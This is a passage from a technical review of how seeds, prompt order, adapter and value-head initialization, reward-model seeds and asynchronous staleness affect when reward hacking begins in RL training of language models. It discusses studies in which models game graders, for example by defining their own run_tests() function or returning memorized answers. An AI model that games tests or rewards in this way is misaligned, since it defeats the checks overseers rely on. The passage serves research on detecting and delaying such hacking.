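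The position of a single prompt matters less in longer runs, because a run that makes several passes over the data reaches every prompt relatively early. It also matters less if many prompts are vulnerable. If 50 of 992 prompts are vulnerable, the first one appears on average about 20 prompts into a random order. With 16 prompts per step, more than 98% of random orders place a vulnerable prompt in the first five steps.

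Entropy only roughly indicates how likely a policy is to use an exploit, because using the exploit more can also lower entropy. The learning rate is a more predictable reason that early prompts have more influence. Deng and colleagues raise it over ten steps and then lower it along a cosine curve, which is a common choice. If such a curve ends at zero, the rate is only 2.4% of its peak when a tenth of the run remains, so an exploit that first appears then is unlikely to become much more common.

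### Competition from honest solutions

Order also determines how often the policy can solve a vulnerable prompt honestly when it arrives, and therefore how large an advantage GRPO gives to an exploit. Suppose one of 16 rollouts uses the exploit, and each of the others has a 10% chance of solving the problem honestly. About 2.5 rollouts earn the reward, and each gets an advantage of about 2.3. If the policy has learned to solve the problem 90% of the time before it sees the prompt, about 14.5 rollouts earn the reward, and each gets an advantage of only about 0.3.

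A random shuffle gives a weak policy some hard problems at the start of training. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on mathematics in Bengali, attributes slow early learning to these problems, because groups in which almost every rollout fails provide little or no signal. With problems ordered by difficulty, one model reached its best checkpoint at step 600 instead of step 2,300, and a smaller one at step 1,300 instead of step 7,300. Final accuracy was nearly the same with either order.

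An exploit gains most in groups without honest successes. Leaving hard problems until later therefore removes some of its early opportunities, but it also concentrates those problems in the late steps, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit on any prompt in the batch. Deng and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their easy-first ordering led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. A random shuffle rarely puts so many hard problems in one batch. If half of all problems are hard, a random batch of 16 contains 14 or more hard ones only about once in 480 steps.

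Results from *Countdown-Code* are consistent with this explanation. Two of its models began to cheat when their rate of honest success stopped rising, and two others began when it fell. But cheating can displace honest solutions, so the timing does not show that weak competition came first.

### Reinforcement that spreads between prompts

An update on one prompt changes the policy on others, so order would matter even if each prompt always supplied the same training data. Take two steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, one on prompt A and one on prompt B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at the starting weights θ, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After the step on A, the gradient for B has changed by about −ηH_B g_A, so the final weights are

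θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The largest terms cancel, and the difference shrinks with the square of the learning rate. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) confirmed the formula to within about 1% for small learning rates, but noted that it holds only for one small step on each task. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used it to predict which of two datasets should come first in supervised instruction tuning. The prediction was right in 98.1% of cases after one step on each dataset and 73.1% after 20, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula is therefore unlikely to identify which pair of neighbouring prompts started an exploit over hundreds of steps.

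Order has a larger effect with AdamW, the optimizer in many language model recipes. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so each gradient keeps moving the weights for several steps. In an example from *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), a gradient from the first of 16 steps has had 82% of its effect by the end, and one from the last step only 10%. Because of this imbalance, the difference between two orders shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, which is much slower than shrinking with its square. Most of the delayed effect arrives within a few steps, so the imbalance matters mainly near the end of a run, and reshuffling between passes can average it out.

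Sweeney measured the resulting noise by fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. The standard deviation of the loss on held-out text was 0.0011 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.0042 at four times that rate. The true difference in loss between the mixtures was only 0.0013, so at the higher rate, comparing one run of each would have picked the wrong mixture 44% of the time. This was supervised training on fixed text, without the feedback through rollouts that drives reinforcement learning runs further apart.

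Several groups have measured how reinforcement learning on one subject affects a model's performance on another. In *CARE-RL* (2026), a model's score for following instructions rose from 28.7 to 38.6 during a stage devoted to that skill, then fell to 36.9 after a second stage on chat and 36.7 after a third on mathematics. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports similar forgetting and finds that training on one subject can limit what the model gains from training on the next. These experiments used long blocks of training on different subjects, whereas a shuffle reorders problems of the same kind.

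The evidence on how problems within a single set affect each other is less consistent. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and that problems the model could already solve came to dominate training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of individual rollouts and found little conflict between them. Both findings could be right, since conflicts too small to notice in one update might add up over a whole run.

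The order of prompts has more effect on reward hacking when hacking on one problem makes hacking on others more likely. One vulnerable prompt near the start can then lead the model to hack across the whole set. Otherwise, the model has to discover how to hack each prompt separately, and the order of the others makes little difference. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others, the GPT-OSS models began to use the new exploits much more readily than the Qwen 3 models, which improved significantly only when the prompt asked them to hack.

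### SimHack's 325 runs

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how order relates to hacking. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode, leaving one of two loopholes open.

In the first environment, which accounts for 305 of the 325 runs, the prompt includes the name of the function that will check the program, run_tests(), but not its code. The model can write its own version of run_tests(), and the grader accepts any program that passes that version. In the second, the prompt contains a few example tests and an instruction to write minimal code, and the grader accepts programs that pass only those examples. In both environments, a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full tests or the environment's weak check.

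The definition of a hack differs between the environments. In the first, it includes failed attempts and correct programs whose test function is weak enough to accept wrong programs. In the second, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the remaining tests. Onset therefore measures how common the behaviour is, not how much reward it earns.

With the usual settings, each step used 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. One pass through the first environment's 992 problems took 62 steps, and runs in that environment averaged 222 steps, so a typical run saw each problem three or four times. The 33 recipes varied the model size, the order and choice of problems, the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

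### How the simulator handles order

For each problem, the simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities for the first environment from 1,024 rollouts per problem.

A simulated step begins with the next problems in the recipe's order. SimHack draws a behaviour for each rollout and computes its advantage within its group, much as GRPO does. It then updates all the problems, including those that were not in the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

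Δ_new = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b)

Δ is the change that training has made to the log-odds of a correct solution or a hack on one problem, relative to "anything else". ρ follows the learning rate. The term b adds the direct influence of the sampled behaviours, while A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. Both b and A depend on fitted numbers for how strongly each behaviour on each problem affects every other problem. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can therefore raise the chance of a hack on another that the run has not yet reached.

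For the main test, the researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order. They then simulated each of eight recipes for the larger model 100 times. The table compares SimHack's errors with the errors from using the median onset of five real runs to predict the median onset of the other five.

| Recipe for the larger model | Error of five real runs | Error of SimHack |
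|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone problems last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| Random shuffle, seed 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Random shuffle, seed 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Easy problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately than five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

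SimHack's error of 11.3% is about half the error of using five runs to predict the median of the other five, but much of this lead comes from the noise in such small samples. When ten runs are split in two, a half with a late median tends to leave the other half with an early one, so the two medians err in opposite directions. A prediction exactly in the middle would have about half the error of predicting one median from the other, or roughly 12%. SimHack's error is therefore about as low as this test allows, and the result does not mean that simulation is better than measurement in general.

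The simulator takes little compute once it has its inputs. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. But 1,024 starting rollouts for each of 992 problems total about a million, roughly as many as the larger model generates in 20 training runs.

### What ten runs with the same order can show

Each of the eight recipes fixes the order of the problems. Even the random shuffles use fixed seeds that are part of the recipe. The large spread in onset among a recipe's ten runs must therefore come from randomness other than prompt order. If onsets are roughly bell-shaped, the errors for the two random shuffles imply that the standard deviations across individual runs were about 28% and 46% of the typical onset.

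Deng and colleagues attribute this spread to the sampling of rollouts and to randomness in the environment. They do not say whether the ten seeds also redraw the random half of the LoRA adapter, so the starting weights may have contributed too. GPU rounding may have as well. Papers differ in what a seed controls. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one seed sets both the shuffle and the adapter's starting weights. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that its seed changed the starting weights but was never passed to the program that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the data in the same order, and the published standard deviations leave out the effect of data order.

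Deng and colleagues record runs without an onset as if onset had come at the last step, T, which also affects the spread. This probably explains the zeros for the lower learning rate. Ten separate runs are unlikely to reach 50% hacking on exactly the same step, so presumably none of them reached it and all ten have the value T. Excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate, the average error is 26.9% for five real runs and 12.9% for SimHack. In other recipes, counting late or absent onsets as T makes the runs look more alike than they were.

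Prompt order appears to change how much the other sources of randomness matter. Five real runs missed by 44.5% when hack-prone problems came last but by only 8.8% when easy problems came first, possibly because some runs with hack-prone problems last reached the threshold while others ended just before it. If the difference is real, prompt order interacts with the other sources, and its total share of the variance is larger than its first-order share.

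Measuring the first-order share would take many random shuffles, but the main test has just two recipes that differ only in the shuffle. With ten runs of each and the spreads estimated above, their medians would have to differ by about 40% to be distinguishable from chance. Even a clear difference between two shuffles would give only a poor estimate of how much results vary across shuffles.

### From curricula to random shuffles

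Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen possible orderings and chose four hand-designed curricula in which simulated hacking began late. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these curricula than with four ordinary orderings. The rate of correct programs without hacking, measured before hacking began, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orderings, the simulated and real onset times had a rank correlation of 0.79.

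Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large between two groups of four. But only one of the ordinary orderings was a random shuffle. The others put easy problems first, hack-prone problems first or hack-prone problems last, and the model trained with easy problems first hacked early. The gain over a random shuffle may therefore be smaller than 96.6%, although the true delay could be even longer for runs recorded at T.

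These results show that order can shift onset a great deal, but two random shuffles differ far less than two curricula do. If the problems' starting hack rates are roughly normally distributed, placing the most hack-prone problems first raises the average rate across the 160 problems in the first ten steps by about 1.5 standard deviations. Between random shuffles, that average typically varies by 0.07 standard deviations, about a twentieth as much. If onset depended only on this average, reshuffling would have a correspondingly small effect.

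A few unusually influential problems could make shuffles matter more. In the second environment, Deng and colleagues used the fitted simulator to rank problems by how much reinforcing a hack on one raises hacking on the others. The top problem is to count the ways to colour a grid, and the model's program just returned memorized answers for three grid sizes. If a handful of such problems start most of the hacking, the timing of those few matters, and an average over 160 problems doesn't capture it. The researchers say later runs confirmed the value of both the ranking and the curricula, but they give detailed results only for the curricula.

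The runs also provide little evidence about whether training will find a rare exploit. Some problems already produced hacks before training, so the researchers could order them by hack rate. If a behaviour never appeared in a problem's starting rollouts, SimHack assigns it a small positive probability, and this arbitrary value affects how soon a simulated run finds the exploit.

Research on ordinary performance has found smaller effects of order. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems with GRPO and PPO, another common algorithm. They compared random sampling with four curricula, two that moved towards harder problems and two towards easier ones. None had a consistent advantage. On the longest chains of arithmetic, for example, the accuracy of one small model rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and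 to 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum. The comparison used a fixed number of steps, and Mordig and colleagues note that order may still affect how fast a model learns. This would fit the faster training in *GanitLLM*, and a difference in onset also measures an effect on speed.

Few experiments on language models that learn from their own outputs vary only the shuffle. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports nine such runs, using two mathematics models and a training method without reward. All nine beat their baselines, so the method's benefit did not depend on a lucky shuffle. But no comparison group kept the shuffle and redrew the rollouts, so the effect of order cannot be separated from that of sampling.

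SimHack could give a first estimate of how much data order affects hacking, using little compute. An experimenter could simulate several hundred random shuffles, repeat each one many times, and compare the variance between shuffles with the variance within them. Deng and colleagues report no such test. The estimate would depend on the simulator's assumptions, but it could indicate whether real runs with many shuffles are worth doing.

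Both the simulated and the real test require an order that is fixed in advance. Some recipes choose the next prompts based on how well the policy currently solves them, so the order depends on earlier rollouts and is no longer an independent source of randomness. An experimenter could record the order from one such run and replay it in others, but those runs would no longer follow the original recipe.

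## Starting weights of added heads and adapters

The Breakout agents described earlier started from entirely random networks, so their seed determined even the first policy. Pretrained language models have random starting weights only in the parts a recipe adds: a LoRA adapter, the value head that some algorithms need, or the output layer of a reward model. A recipe that trains a pretrained model's own weights with GRPO adds none of these to the model it trains, so it has no initialization seed, and a "lucky initialization" cannot explain why one run learned an exploit and another did not.

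### What an adapter's seed can change

LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the adapter's rank (the number of rows in A) and α is a fixed scaling factor. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) describes the default in PEFT, a widely used adapter library, which starts A at random values and B at zero. BA is then zero whatever A contains, so W = W₀. Every seed therefore starts with the same policy and the same probability that a rollout in the first batch contains the exploit.

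Comparing two runs that differ only in their adapter seed tests whether the random streams are separate. With deterministic kernels, both runs should produce the same first batch of rollouts, token for token. If they don't, the adapter probably shares a random stream with the shuffle or the sampler.

The seed begins to matter at the first update. Let G be the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, and let s = α/r. The chain rule gives

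∂L/∂B = sGAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = sBᵀG = 0

so only B moves. After one plain gradient step with learning rate η,

W₁ = W₀ − ηs²GAᵀA

Training the full weights would have subtracted ηG. The extra factor AᵀA in the adapter's update removes every part of the gradient outside the space spanned by the rows of A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter can respond to only 16 random directions at first. AdamW changes the size of the step but not this space. A also starts to change at the second step, because B is no longer zero.

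A small calculation suggests that the seed has some influence on how strongly one rewarded exploit reinforces itself and how far that reinforcement spreads to other prompts. Suppose the gradient comes from a single token whose input to the layer is x. The update then changes the layer's output on an input x′ in proportion to (Ax)·(Ax′). If x′ = x, this is the squared length of Ax, which varies by about 35% between seeds for r = 16. If x′ is unrelated to x, full-weight training would leave the output on x′ unchanged, but the adapter changes it randomly, in either direction, by about 25% of the effect on x.

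A model has many adapted layers, so some of this randomness averages out. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much remains. The researchers trained adapters with 15 different seeds to predict brain activity in people watching films, then compared the changes each pair of adapters made to the model. The weight updates were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, because each lay in the space of its own random A. The changes to a single module's output had a similarity of 0.151. By layer 32, where the researchers read out the model's features, the similarity had risen to 0.860, and the changes in the final predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Two adapters can therefore learn nearly the same thing with almost unrelated weight updates, so distance between weights is a poor measure of whether two runs learned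 the same exploit.

The averaging was slower than it would be if each layer's randomness were independent. A model that assumed independence predicted a similarity of 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, while Ying and colleagues observed 0.43 to 0.54. Their adapters also learned from a fixed set of recordings. In reinforcement learning, rounding errors are enough to make two runs sample different rollouts, and the differences that remain after the first update are likely to be much larger. Changing the adapter's seed therefore soon changes the rollouts as well. The seed's total share could be large for this reason alone, even if no A favours the exploit in general. Running every adapter seed with every rollout stream would show whether any A does.

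An adapter can also start with A at zero and B random. The first policy is again the same for every seed, but B now restricts which outputs of the layer can change. Hayou and colleagues found that this version performs worse on average, probably because it is stable only at lower learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends random values in both matrices, which makes training less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. The random values add a little noise to the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning can correct this noise, but each seed still starts with a slightly different policy and a slightly different chance of sampling the exploit.

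An experimenter can also avoid the random draw by computing the adapter's starting matrices from the pretrained weights. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA under GRPO with PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants that do this. If the computation is exact, every run starts from the same adapter. But this changes the recipe, so it can't show whether the random A mattered in the original. The same experiments run without dropout, which sets random parts of the adapter's input to zero during training. A recipe that keeps dropout needs another random stream for it.

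### Seeds that change several things at once

Many adapter experiments use one seed for every source of randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek, using supervised training on fixed text before any reinforcement learning. Only the seed changed between runs, and it set both the adapter's random matrix A and the order of the data.

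| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the developers had measured in single runs, and it led them to withdraw five conclusions. They say that scores varied about twice as much between training runs as they would between different samples of 1,000 questions, a variation they put at ±3.4 points. This seems to compare a range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling questions is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, at 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs are too few to establish this ratio, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

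The design cannot show whether A or the shuffle caused the bad run. Seed 43 may have produced a poor A, a poor order, or an A and an order that were harmful only in combination. GPU rounding may also have contributed. Running 100 seeds would give a much better estimate of the overall spread but wouldn't divide it between the two sources. Nine runs that combine each of three values of A with each of three shuffles could begin to separate them, though only a large difference would be visible.

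Other behaviour was similar across seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and each model's typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. The language may have been stable because the training data taught it directly. The share of answers in the wrong form varied between seeds, so a grader that checks for a particular final line would have given the three models very different rewards at the start of reinforcement learning.

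Changing a single seed that controls several sources of randomness can still expose a false result. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) first reports adapters trained on four amounts of data, all with seed 42. Their score on the test measure, where lower is better, fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew, and the confidence interval for one of the steps excluded zero. All four were then repeated with three new seeds, each of which changed the adapter's starting weights, the data order and dropout. The averages were almost the same at every size, between 0.0397 and 0.0407. The confidence interval had accounted for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

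Using the same seed for two training methods does not necessarily make their scores vary together. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for a classifier of unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds that each set the starting weights and batch order for both methods. The correlation between the paired scores was −0.36, which with 15 pairs is compatible with no relationship. If some seeds were good in general, the correlation should be positive.

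In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, the seed did not change the data order, so runs differed only in their starting weights and dropout. These differences gave standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011. The paper calls this a lower bound on the full variation, but that is true only on average over data orders, because a particular order can make runs unusually sensitive to their starting weights.

### The value head in PPO

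Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, uses a value network to predict how much reward a rollout will earn. GRPO's comparison within groups removes the need for one, as *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains. A value head, usually one linear layer on top of a language model, updates the prediction after every token. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give the usual estimate of the advantage at token t:

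Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … , where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the predicted reward given the text so far, and r_t is the reward at token t, which is usually zero until the end. Each δ measures how much one token raised the expected reward. The discount γ is normally 1 for language models, and λ, often 0.95, gives less weight to later tokens.

A value head with random weights makes random predictions. Suppose V is wrong by e_t at token t. With γ = 1, collecting the terms shows that the advantage is wrong by

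−e_t + (1 − λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + λ²e_{t+3} + …)

The first term adds noise but no bias, because e_t is the same whichever token the policy chooses next. The second is a weighted average of the errors over roughly the next 20 tokens when λ = 0.95, and those errors depend on the chosen token. If a token leads to text that the random head values too highly, PPO reinforces that token even if the rollout gets no reward. An error that is the same at every token mostly cancels, except near the end of the rollout.

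The actual reward also has less direct effect on earlier tokens. With λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of it directly reaches a token 100 places before the end. If an exploit begins early in a rollout and the reward comes much later, the head's errors can easily outweigh the reward at the token where the exploit began.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that large starting values cause huge advantages and unstable updates. It suggests starting with either zeros or random weights with a spread of 1/√d, where d is the number of features the head receives. If the features have a typical size of 1 and 1/√d is the standard deviation, the first predictions have a standard deviation of about 1. When rewards are 0 or 1, that is about as large as the difference between failure and success, so even weights this small can have a considerable effect.

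Setting the starting weights to zero entirely removes the seed's effect on a head with a single linear layer. Every run then starts by predicting zero for every token. A head with a random hidden layer and a final layer of zeros behaves more like a LoRA adapter, since its first predictions don't depend on the seed but its later ones do.

The alternative is a warm-up, in which the value network trains before the policy changes. In the procedure of Yuan and colleagues, a fixed policy generates responses and the value network learns to predict the rewards with λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength. Once the prediction error is low, the researchers save the network and load it in all later experiments, so every run starts with the same value-network weights. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same steps. If each run did its own warm-up, the networks would make similar predictions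 but would not be identical.

Yuan and colleagues developed the warm-up to correct a systematic bias. They had started the value network from a reward model, which scored unfinished answers too low. Early tokens therefore appeared too good, and the policy learned to write short answers. The warm-up and a second change, using different values of λ for the policy and the value network, together raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. A bias like this would push every run in the same direction, so it would not make two runs of the same recipe diverge.

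The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that starting the value model from a reward model is still common. *Tulu 3* (2024) did this even though a program checked the answers, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that it can greatly improve the first updates to the policy. The value head then needs no new random weights.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compares this method with a random head on a fine-tuned language model. The choice affected numerical stability early in training, but both versions converged to similar results. The paper does not compare seeds or track exploits, but its results suggest that PPO soon corrects a poorly initialized head. If a run first samples a rare exploit at step 100, the head has already been trained on about 100 batches, and its seed matters mainly because the early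 updates gave each run a different policy.

### The reward model's head

The starting weights of a reward model affect its training, which happens before the reinforcement learning run begins. A reward model is usually a language model given a new output layer for scoring answers and trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Its mistakes determine which exploits earn reward, so changing the seed for its starting weights can create or remove an exploit. The starting weights of an adapter or value head can only change how the policy responds to the exploits that exist.

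It is easiest to see how this could happen when only the head is trained. The head scores an answer with features h as w·h, where w holds the head's weights. Each training pair moves w along the difference between the two answers' features, so any part of the starting w that is perpendicular to all these differences never changes. Two heads could therefore score the training pairs identically and still disagree about answers with unusual features, and reinforcement learning would push the policy towards unusual answers that score well. In practice, large datasets leave few such perpendicular directions, weight decay shrinks the starting weights along them, and most recipes train the whole model. A head that starts at zero has no random starting weights to retain.

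Most projects train a reward model once and use it for every run, so its seed is the same across runs and cannot explain why two of them diverged. A different seed could make an exploit disappear when another team trains a new reward model on the same data.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are small by current standards. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models were almost equally good on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, three billion parameters, accuracy on summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

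The reward models disagreed much more about which answer was best. Eisenstein and colleagues had each model choose from 16 answers to the same prompt. When two of the largest models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, they chose the same summary 57% of the time and the same dialogue reply 55% of the time. With different pretraining seeds, the figures were 40% and 44%. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

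The reward models also overrated the summaries they chose. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced 47% of the drop seen with different pretraining. For the smallest models, the figure was 27%.

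Some of these differences carried over to reinforcement learning. In the dialogue task, the researchers trained policies against five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of them, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. If the researchers trained only one policy per reward model, luck in the policy's own training could also explain the difference. Other exploits appeared with every reward model. For example, all the policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which suggests that the data or the task was the cause.

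The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the head's starting weights. A pretraining seed changes the whole network and the sample of text it learns from, and the paper does not specify what the fine-tuning seed controls. Yang and Park likewise found that pretraining seeds mattered more. They fine-tuned seven of their small models with 14 data orders each, and the order had much effect only on models near the border between good and bad results.

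Later researchers have mostly tried to cancel such differences by combining several reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters protected better against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads on one shared model, possibly because heads that use the same features make more of the same mistakes. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. In the dialogue task, the average of the five reward models encouraged lists as much as three of the five did.

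An older experiment separated the effect of a head's starting weights from the effect of the data order, although it used classifiers instead of reward models. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about text. The new output layer had 2,048 random weights. They ran every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and every combination of 15 and 15 on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in total.

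| Standard deviation of the score | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vary | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Starting weights fixed | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Data order fixed | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |

Holding either the starting weights or the data order constant barely reduced the spread. Squaring the figures gives a rough first-order share for each source. The share for the starting weights is 9% to 21% on the small datasets and zero on the larger one, while the share for the data order is 6% to 12% on the small datasets and 27% on the larger one. The rest is interaction or noise from dropout and GPU rounding, which the grid cannot separate because each combination ran only once. On the small datasets, much of the spread came from failed runs that did little better than always giving the most common answer.

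Dodge and colleagues conclude that some starting weights and some data orders are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every dataset. But they picked these seeds after seeing the results, and the best and worst of 25 will usually look different by chance. If we correct for this strictly, by multiplying each p-value by the number of possible pairs, only two of the eight differences remain significant, those for starting weights on MRPC and data order on SST.

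The comparison across datasets is more convincing. One set of starting weights ranked first on two datasets, second on another and third on the last. If the rankings were random, the chance that any set would reach the top three on all four would be about 0.5%. A set of a few thousand random starting weights can therefore be slightly better or worse in general, at least for a classifier that learns from a small dataset. Some starting weights might also be better or worse for a reward head, but the difference would show up as a tendency to reward particular mistakes, which accuracy on ordinary test pairs could easily miss.

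## Stale rollouts in asynchronous training

A seed can fix the starting weights, the prompt order and the sampling of rollouts. Asynchronous training adds randomness that no seed controls, because the order in which rollouts finish can vary between runs. It also trains the policy on rollouts from older versions of itself. The average lag is a setting that affects every run of a recipe, so a study of randomness has to separate its effect from that of the finishing order.

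### Why the trainer doesn't wait

In synchronous training, the system waits for the longest rollout in each batch. Most rollouts end much earlier, leaving many GPUs nearly idle. *Seer* (2025) reports that the last stretch, when only a few long rollouts are still running, can take nearly half the generation time. Asynchronous training avoids the wait because generation continues during updates.

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 250 steps in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours for a synchronous version of the same system. The two models scored 42.2% and 42.0%, respectively, on competition problems. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports about 60% more throughput, also without a loss in performance. According to *Seer*, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for its convergence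 and stable rewards. A synchronous run that waits for every rollout has no race condition, but it still uses slightly stale rollouts if it makes several updates from each batch.

### One rollout, several policies

Suppose a machine starts a rollout with version 100 of the policy, and the trainer produces versions 101, 102 and 103 while the machine is still generating. In AReaL, the machine pauses at each new version, loads the new weights, recomputes its stored intermediate results for the text so far, and continues from the same token. The finished rollout therefore has four segments, each from a different version of the policy. It goes to the grader and then into a buffer, and the trainer picks it up when the policy has reached version 105. Its first tokens are then five updates stale and its last tokens two. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during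 generation (three updates here) from the lag that builds up during waiting (two updates here).

In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) also change the weights in the middle of a rollout. To save time, they keep the intermediate results computed with the old weights, and they found that this made the sampled text only slightly less like the current policy's. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) discards any rollout that spans more than a set number of policies. AReaL doesn't start a new rollout if the ones already started would fill too many future batches. Simpler systems send out new weights only once every S updates, so the lag climbs from 0 to S − 1 and then resets. With the four-step schedule of Zheng and colleagues, the lag would average 1.5 updates, not counting time in a queue.

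### What importance ratios do to a rare exploit

Trainers usually correct for staleness with the importance ratio of each token *a* after text *s*:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

π_old is the policy that sampled the token, and π_new is the policy that the trainer is updating. If ρ is 3, the token has become three times as likely since the rollout. Rounding differences between the inference engine and the trainer also move ρ away from 1, even without any lag.

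Multiplying a token's push by ρ compensates for the old policy having sampled it too rarely or too often. A few very large ratios could dominate an update, so trainers limit them by clipping or truncation. Clipping, as in PPO and GRPO, removes the push on a token with a positive advantage once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. Truncation keeps the push but weights it by min(ρ, c), where c is a constant.

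Suppose an exploit depends on one unlikely token, and a stale rollout containing that token earned a positive advantage. The table shows how strongly the update reinforces the token, relative to an update with no correction.

| Correction | Token has risen from 0.1% to 0.3% | Token has fallen from 0.3% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
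| Truncation at 5 | 3 | 0.33 |

If an exploit is becoming more common, clipping stops stale rollouts that found it from reinforcing it, while truncation gives them extra weight. If the exploit is becoming less common, both methods reduce the weight of stale rollouts that might have revived it.

The importance ratio can only reweight rollouts that are in the batch. If the current policy has just begun to use an exploit and the stale batch contains no example of it, the update can't reinforce it. The ratio also leaves the advantage unchanged. If only one rollout in a stale group of 16 used the exploit, it keeps its advantage of 3.9, even if half of the current policy's rollouts now use the exploit and would each get an advantage of only 1 in a fresh group.

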